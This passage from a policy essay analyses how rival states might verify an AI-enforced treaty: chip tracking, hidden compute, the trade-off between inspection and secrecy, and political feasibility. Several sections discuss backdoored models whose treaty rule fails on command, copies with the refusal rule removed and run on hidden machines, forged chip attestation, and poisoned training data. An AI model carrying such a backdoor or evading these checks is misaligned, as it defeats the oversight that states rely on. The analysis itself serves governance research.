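| Taps and other devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues); one to two years for the monitoring technology in Plan A (*Introducing Plan A*) |
| New security features inside the chips | Several years before enough chips have them (Harack and colleagues) |
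| A full system for rules on data-centre computing | Not ready today; ready after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| A full system for rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited today; still limited after five years (Harack and colleagues) |

The shorter estimates are for building the devices, while the five-year estimate is for a treaty that a state could rely on. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical checks until researchers solve a long list of open problems. The last row matters because A's most dangerous agents may be in weapons rather than data centres.

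Another reason for caution is that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on December 5, 2026, that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. If the weaknesses affect the signatures a chip uses for attestation, someone who knew the method could forge confirmation that the approved model was running. The companies told the US government first, so China in particular would have reason to distrust any scheme that relied on the older algorithms.

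Cryptographers designed the US post-quantum standards to withstand quantum computers, basing them on different mathematical problems from the older algorithms. A treaty system could use these standards from the start and let engineers replace any algorithm that later fails. Replacing an algorithm is much easier in a separate device than in millions of finished chips. In the meantime, physical inspection and power readings would give B some protection, because they don't depend on keeping a key secret.

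### Looking for a hidden system

All of these checks take place in data centres that B knows about. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to show that it lacks one. B has to search for hidden systems and decide how much to infer from finding nothing.

Most proposals rely on finding chips, because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Under Plan A, the US–China deal recommended in *AI 2040*, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones through sales records and other evidence, and move them all to data centres that each side could inspect. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan's creators estimate that it would locate 98.5 percent of existing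 chips.

They assume that a rival would hide the other 1.5 percent of the chips and use them to build the most dangerous military AI it could. The known chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to 1, and they argue that a project with so few chips would progress slowly. They calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so the two countries should achieve what they want from the deal before then.

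That ratio becomes less reassuring over time, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Suppose that each year, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third of what it was. After four years, the hidden chips could train a model that would have needed the country's whole stock at the start. The open projects would normally have moved further ahead by then, but Plan A has them stop for years at the level of top human experts, which gives a hidden project time to catch up. For this reason, Alexander accepts that the deal cannot last forever. Once ordinary university hardware can train a dangerous AI, he writes, anyone could be hiding enough of it.

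The 98.5 percent figure may also be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total. Sales records are least useful for these chips, because the buyers tried to keep their names and locations out of them. The 1.5 percent of China's total that Plan A expects to miss would equal about 30,000 H100s. If the search missed a tenth of the smuggled chips, those alone would equal 66,000.

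*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining supply records with power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that satellite images did not always match what companies had announced. Satellites are much less useful for detecting data centres underground or under the sea, or projects spread over many small sites.

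The people working on a secret AI project may be harder to hide than its machines. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent, and a government would also choose those 20 carefully and watch them. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so a rival will be less able to rely on leaks. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could also require AI systems working as engineers to refuse such work and report it, though someone could remove that behaviour.

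Training a powerful model takes many chips, but running a copy of it takes far fewer. Baker and colleagues designed most of their checks to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they warn that smaller uses could go unnoticed. This gap may be tolerable in a treaty that limits training, but it is more serious in one that depends on A's agents refusing certain orders. A could copy a model, remove the rule, and keep the copy on a few hidden machines for the one job that the approved agents would refuse.

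### When inspection gives away too much

More inspection would help with all of these problems, but it would also help an enemy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this trade-off explains why rival states so seldom limit their weapons. B needs to see enough to be sure that A is complying, while A needs to hide enough to stay safe in a war with B. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies both, and often no level does.

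The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban show how hard it can be for rivals to agree on inspections. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The inspections would have helped distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they were also an opportunity to spy. If each inspection had, say, a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret test, three would expose it 66 percent of the time and seven would do so 92 percent. If the United States needed 90 percent and the Soviet Union could not risk a fourth inspection, no number would have suited both. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

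An AI inspector could learn much more than whether A is complying. Daley lists how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support its armed forces. A list of chip locations would also give a rival targets if it were considering an attack on A's data centres. Better analysis increases these risks, because B can store harmless-looking reports and use stronger AI to draw new conclusions from them years later. Improved monitoring tools may therefore reduce how much A is willing to share.

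Harack and colleagues think that workable compromises between verification and secrecy exist for most AI treaties. The trade-off is mild when a check reveals little beyond compliance, or when B's spies already know the rest, but severe when inspectors must enter places that matter to a government's survival. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him.

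### Ways to reveal less

The neutral data centre is meant to let B test A's model without seeing it. If each test produces only a pass or a fail, it can leak at most one bit. A one-terabyte model file contains 8 trillion bits, so at a million tests a day, a dishonest tester would need about 22,000 years to smuggle it out. But those tests could also leak 125 kilobytes of other information every day, enough for a list of military sites. A could guard against this by checking the tests beforehand, but then it could also train its model to pass them. Harack and colleagues recommend making the testing equipment open to everyone while keeping the content of the tests secret, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

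Daley calls the general aim filterability. A should be able to confirm what B's equipment collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise that inspectors will ignore whatever else they see. He thinks no one has yet shown that this can be done for the largest AI systems against a hostile state.

Harack and colleagues suggest building data centres inside shipping containers so that their location can also stay secret. Inspectors would check and seal a container, and A's armed forces could then move it to an undisclosed place while the monitoring equipment kept working. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would cost much less to do now than later.

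Neutral inspectors could check A and tell B only whether A had complied. A would have less to fear from them than from B's own officers, but B might trust their findings less. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the inspection arrangements of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest, between 54 and 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members, scored 19. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but they suggest that inspections are toughest when two rivals can each demand the same of the other. Neutral staff may be most useful for running the sealed facility and judging disputed results, while each state's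 own experts check the hardware.

The two states could also train the model together. B would then know what data went into it and would already have the weights, so A would have no model secrets to protect from the tests. Joint training would also make some backdoors harder to plant. Goldwasser and colleagues described one method in which the cheat tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the two states could block that method by generating those numbers together. But each would have to watch for poisoned data from the other. And, as with a joint laboratory, A could take the model home and alter it in secret, which makes the search for hidden machines more important.

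### Which belief is hardest to justify

Verifying which model is running, and whether anyone has changed it, depends mainly on engineering and access. The methods are immature, but researchers can describe what a finished system would do, and B could test such a system by trying to cheat it.

Hidden systems are harder to check because B has nothing to inspect, but B can estimate how many chips are unaccounted for and how much a rival could do with them. B may be able to tolerate a small number for some years if the systems it can see are much stronger than the hidden ones. That tolerance will shrink as building a dangerous AI takes less hardware.

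The hardest belief to justify is that the model has the rule and will keep it when A's government most wants it broken. Even with the weights, the training data and unlimited time for testing, B might still be unable to rule out a well-made backdoor or a failure in a situation nobody thought to test. A mistake here would also be worse than missing a hidden project, because a hidden project would have a small part of A's computing power, while a rule that failed on command would release every approved agent at once.

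A treaty that limits only the amount of computing power, or which machines may train new models, does not require B to predict how a model will behave. The main difficulty is hidden chips, and B has a better chance of checking compliance than it would with a treaty enforced by the AI itself.

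## Whether governments would accept such a device and rivals would be reassured by it

Even if engineers could lock a treaty rule into state A's AI and rival state B could inspect the lock, A's government would still have to agree to install it, and B's government would have to stake its country's survival on it. No government has yet faced this choice, so the political arguments are based mostly on older treaties and officials' statements about milder measures.

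### What the stronger state gives up

Patell and Guest place their own strongest ideas (escrow, active shields and automatic degradation) far outside what national security officials would normally consider. They think the United States would be very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they find it far from obvious that it should. They would reserve such devices for a time when preventive war looked like a serious danger.

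The stronger state, A, might refuse the device if it thinks war is unlikely. Suppose the device would remove the danger of war but restrict A's freedom, and A values that loss at 5 and the loss from a war at 20. If A is sure that B will otherwise attack, it gains 15 by accepting. If it puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent, accepting prevents an average loss of only 2, which is less than the 5 it gives up. A accepts only if it thinks the chance is above 25 percent. B therefore has a reason to exaggerate its fear, and A may dismiss even a sincere warning.

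Some of A's officials would also deny that B has much to fear. Fearon makes this case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other despite AI, because a defender can use decoys and other countermeasures and an attacker can never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, shares Patell and Guest's concern that even a mistaken fear could lead to an attack. If Fearon is right, A would also lose less by accepting the device, because it could not safely use the option it was giving up.

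Another objection is that reassuring an adversary is a concession it has not earned. Patell and Guest reply that reassurance is meant to spare the United States a very costly war, even one it would probably win. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States arranged its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

### Would a rival sign in order to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why China would want an AI arms control treaty. First, they expect Beijing to cheat. They argue that American companies would mostly comply because American courts and agencies enforce treaties as law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed the rules. Second, they think China is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, and would gain from any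 rule that slowed the leader while China sped up.

The paper cites two precedents. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and the other parties knew but lacked the will to respond. The Soviet Union, according to the paper, had an extremely poor record of keeping arms control agreements. The paper predicts that inspections will fail for AI because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, so inspectors would have no distinct weapons to count.

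But China's interest in a treaty is weak evidence that it plans to cheat, because a weaker state that meant to keep its word would want one just as much. If B would otherwise lose 20 by fighting a war, it gains up to 20 from an enforced tie. Honest and dishonest governments would both sign, so A learns little from B's signature and has to rely on its chances of catching a breach.

A treaty rule inside the AI could narrow the legal gap between the United States and China that worries Dodge and Hochberg, because an agent that refuses forbidden orders does not need a court to enforce the rule. But the United States would have to confirm that Chinese models had the rule, which is the hardest thing to check. If it could not, the device might widen the gap, since American courts, journalists and employees would probably expose a cheating government sooner than their Chinese counterparts could.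 An automatic penalty would help with the problem seen after Versailles, when the Allies detected German violations but lacked the political will to act on them.

China has its own reasons for distrust. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power, so a promise that covered only the US government's models would leave out many of the systems that worry them. China has also seen the United States leave the Iran nuclear deal after a change of president.

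Dodge and Hochberg instead propose denying China chips, cloud access, software and talent while the United States develops AI as fast as it can. They cite estimates that put the half-life of the West's hold on these inputs at five to ten years, and they concede that enforcement has gaps. In one review of public tenders, at least eleven Chinese organisations were seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. If the policy worked, China would also expect the United States to get further ahead, and its fear of that could lead to a preventive war.

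### Being able to check a deal and wanting one

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman criticizes Plan A, the US–China deal recommended in *AI 2040*. He argues that even perfect inspections could only show whether a state has broken an obligation, and could not give it a reason to keep accepting the deal as leaders and the balance of power change. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

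For example, suppose A insists on at least 70 percent of the gains from AI and B on at least 40 percent. The demands add up to 110 percent, so no split satisfies both, however good the inspectors are. But the likely damage from a war could lead A to lower its demand to 60 percent and B to 35 percent, which would make a deal possible. Whether Friedman is right therefore depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks failing to reach a deal would be.

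Plan A's creators expect Chinese leaders to change their position once they see the stakes, but Friedman doubts that greater alarm would be enough. He argues that the leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI under their own control to a stronger one from an international project that exposed their research and weakened the Party. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, courts can block the government, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Plan A's creators largely accept that their plan is unlikely, and their individual estimates of its chance of happening range from 3 to 15 percent.

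This objection is most serious for a jointly specified system, because each state would have to give up its national AI. If each state instead built a narrow rule into its own agents, both would keep their national systems. Friedman also criticises Plan A for putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each side could destroy the other's data centres. He warns that this could tempt a state to seize or sabotage them first in a crisis. The same danger would apply to Patell and Guest's idea of keeping American chips abroad.

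### What Beijing and Washington have said

China supports cooperation on AI safety but insists on national sovereignty. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles, along with safety and controllability. It favours the United Nations as the main channel for digital governance and encourages leading countries to set up joint laboratories and platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that a later plan on AI ethics calls on countries to act in light of their national conditions.

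President Xi has put human control at the centre of his talks with President Trump. According to China's account of their September 2026 meeting, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*).

China's principles of sovereignty and human control could support a commitment device or count against it. A clause that forbids American AI to violate other countries' sovereignty would give China something it already asks for, but a foreign government holding a key to Chinese chips would violate the same principle. Human control rules out an AI that starts a war by itself, but it might also rule out one that refuses an order from China's leaders.

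The American government is wary of binding rules even at home. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), Trump signed an order in June 2026 that rejected mandatory licensing in favor of a voluntary scheme, in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in China that November, he accepted that the risks needed careful management but said Washington would resist measures that stifled AI. Days earlier, the United States had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

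Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to let its own AI refuse its orders to uphold a treaty with the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, thinks enforceable, mutually binding agreements are probably impossible for now. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, adds that China has the world's most extensive AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models. These rules show that Beijing is willing to constrain companies, which is much easier for a government than constraining itself.

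### Should an AI be able to refuse its government?

This question was sensitive enough to cause a public dispute in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

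Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. He also accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not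 want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

They were not arguing about treaties, and a treaty rule does not fit neatly into either category of Amodei's distinction. An AI that refuses to help with a first strike is not setting policy, but it is doing more than completing a task. If a legislature had adopted the rule and could repeal it, the rule would probably meet his standard of democratic legitimacy, but B wants a rule that A cannot repeal alone.

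Amodei also said that society should never trade self-determination for security, and a permanent lock would make that trade to some extent. Ordinary treaties and constitutions also restrict later governments, so a narrow lock with a clear procedure for ending it would be easier to defend than a broad one. Politicians would still have to defend it to voters. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told Axios that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

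### Why a device need not be perfect

Many of the objections would matter less if a device only had to make B somewhat less afraid. In the example from the first section, B prefers war once it puts the chance of domination above 0.2. Suppose B makes these estimates:

- The chance that domination is possible at all is 0.5.
- If it is possible, the chance that A achieves it is 0.6.
- If A achieves it, the chance that A would use it against B is 0.8.

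The overall danger is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, so B prefers war. If A installs a partial device that lowers the last figure to 0.6, the danger falls to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, and B does better to wait.

B does not need much faith in the device for this to happen. If a working device would always stop A from using its advantage, a one-in-four chance that it works lowers the chance that A uses that advantage from 0.8 to 0.6. The danger falls below 0.2 once the chance that the device works passes one in six. Patell and Guest think any one of the policies available today would probably be inadequate, but that several together might be enough. If each policy cut the danger by a tenth, one would lower it from 0.24 to 0.216, and a second would lower it to 0.194.

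These margins are small, and B's other estimates can change. If A's lead grew and B raised its second figure from 0.6 to 0.8, the danger would return to 0.24 even with the device. If B became 90 percent sure that domination was possible and 90 percent sure that A would achieve it, the device would need about a 69 percent chance of working. A partial device is therefore most useful early, while B is still unsure about A's capabilities.

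Installing the device could also frighten B. Patell and Guest warn that tighter rules for AI-derived weapons might lead others to think that such weapons are on the way. If B raised its first figure from 0.5 to 0.6 as a result, the danger with the device would be 0.216, again above the threshold. Patell and Guest expect the benefits of tighter rules to outweigh this risk, because new rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

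### Simpler ways to reassure a rival

A could also reassure B without putting a rule inside its AI. The table shows how four simpler measures might change B's decision, starting from the original danger of 0.24. The effect sizes are invented.

| Measure | Effect in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power | B's estimate that A would achieve domination falls from 0.6 to 0.45 | Danger 0.18; B waits |
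| Balanced capabilities | The same estimate falls to 0.4 | Danger 0.16; B waits |
| Shared benefits | B receives benefits worth 10, which it would lose through war or domination | Threshold rises to about 0.27; B waits |
| Ordinary diplomacy | B's estimate that A would use its advantage falls from 0.8 to 0.75 | Danger 0.225; B still prefers war |

Limits on computing power are easier to check than a rule inside a model, but such a rule could add further protection by restricting how A uses the computing power it is allowed. This would be useful if dangerous work came to need only small amounts of computing power.

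A balance of capabilities, which is also the aim of Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory, protects B even if A's intentions change. Patell and Guest name it as an alternative to restraint and say researchers should compare the two. But it requires the leader to give up its lead, which Friedman thinks Washington would refuse to do. A treaty-following AI would let A keep more of its lead, but B would have to trust the rule. Such an AI could also serve as a safeguard if the balance slipped.

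Sharing benefits gives B more to lose from a war. Mueller lists such positive inducements as one of three strategies for preventing attacks on AI projects, along with defending the projects and threatening retaliation. China has shown interest in this kind of sharing, at least with other countries. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a national plan that includes better access to computing power and more open-source development. But a promise to share future wealth also has a commitment problem, since A could stop paying once it was strong, though agents that made the payments automatically would help.

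Diplomacy is the easiest measure to take, but usually the weakest by itself. Governments give up nothing by offering private assurances, so the assurances prove little. Patell and Guest still see uses for regular talks, which can show what a government cares about, draw attention to shared interests such as curing diseases, and reveal whether the other side is considering an attack. Because talks continue over time, they can also provide new evidence when leaders change.

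Sheehan argues for what he calls AI safety in parallel, in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and shares some of what it learns. He does not expect talks between them to make either side trust the other's intentions, but they could show whether the other side understands a risk and has worked seriously on it. A commitment device would give diplomats something more concrete to discuss than intentions, but they would have to negotiate its rules first.

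Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control suits AI badly because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed. They instead propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. If this worked, a treaty could apply its strictest rules to the marked systems and leave most civilian AI alone, though a government could still use an unmarked civilian model for military work.

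### Small first steps

Publishing the specifications of government models would be one of the easiest steps towards an AI-based device. The specifications could include the sovereignty clause and the public procedure for changes that Patell and Guest suggest. A might keep the specifications of its most dangerous military models secret, but it could at least publish a few principles that applied to every model, including the classified ones.

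Patell and Guest also suggest adopting a formal policy against first strikes and appointing officials with a record of restraint. But appointments are easy to reverse, and the type-shift problem applies to individual officials too.

Other proposals would build habits of cooperation without restricting what either government's AI may do. The GCSP article recommends testing the most powerful models before release and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. It would define those models partly by a training compute threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

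Friedman's own list of concessions includes advance notifications, common tests for catastrophic capabilities, and limited access to declared civilian data centres. He wants them to be reversible, with agreed periods for withdrawal. He would also consider easing export controls in return for compliance. Sheehan opposes trading chips for safety promises because he thinks a government that acts on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. His objection is persuasive for safety research, where effort is hard to measure, but less so for data centre access, because inspectors can see whether they have been let in.

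The two governments could combine some of these ideas in a trial. Each could publish the specification of a civilian government model, perhaps one that answers tax questions, and let the other's experts test whether the model follows the specification and whether the same model is still running a month later. Neither side would risk its security, and each could try to cheat to see whether the other noticed.
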